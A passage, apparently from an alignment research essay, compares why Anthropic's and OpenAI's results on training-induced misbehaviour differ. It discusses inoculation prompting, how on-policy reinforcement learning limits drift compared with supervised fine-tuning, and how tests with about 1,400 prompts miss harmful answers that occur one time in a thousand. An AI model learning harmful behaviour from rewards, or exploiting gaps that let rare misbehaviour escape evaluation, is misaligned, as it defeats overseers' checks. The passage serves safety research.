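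Anthropic and OpenAI got opposite results because their rewards encouraged different behavior. But inoculation prompting changed the outcome without changing which actions were rewarded, so how the network represents the situation must matter too. That representation may differ enough between models to explain the mixed replications.

On-policy sampling probably explains some of the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. A policy mostly samples outputs to which it already assigns high probability, whereas supervised fine-tuning on another model's examples can force large changes at unlikely tokens. Eshuijs and colleagues see this restriction as a natural safety buffer. The buffer weakens when the reward favours something harmful that the policy can reach in small steps.

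All of these tests can reliably detect only behaviour that is fairly common. If training raised the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand on every prompt, Cho and colleagues' 1,418 prompts would produce about 1.4 harmful answers on average, and about a quarter of such tests would find none.
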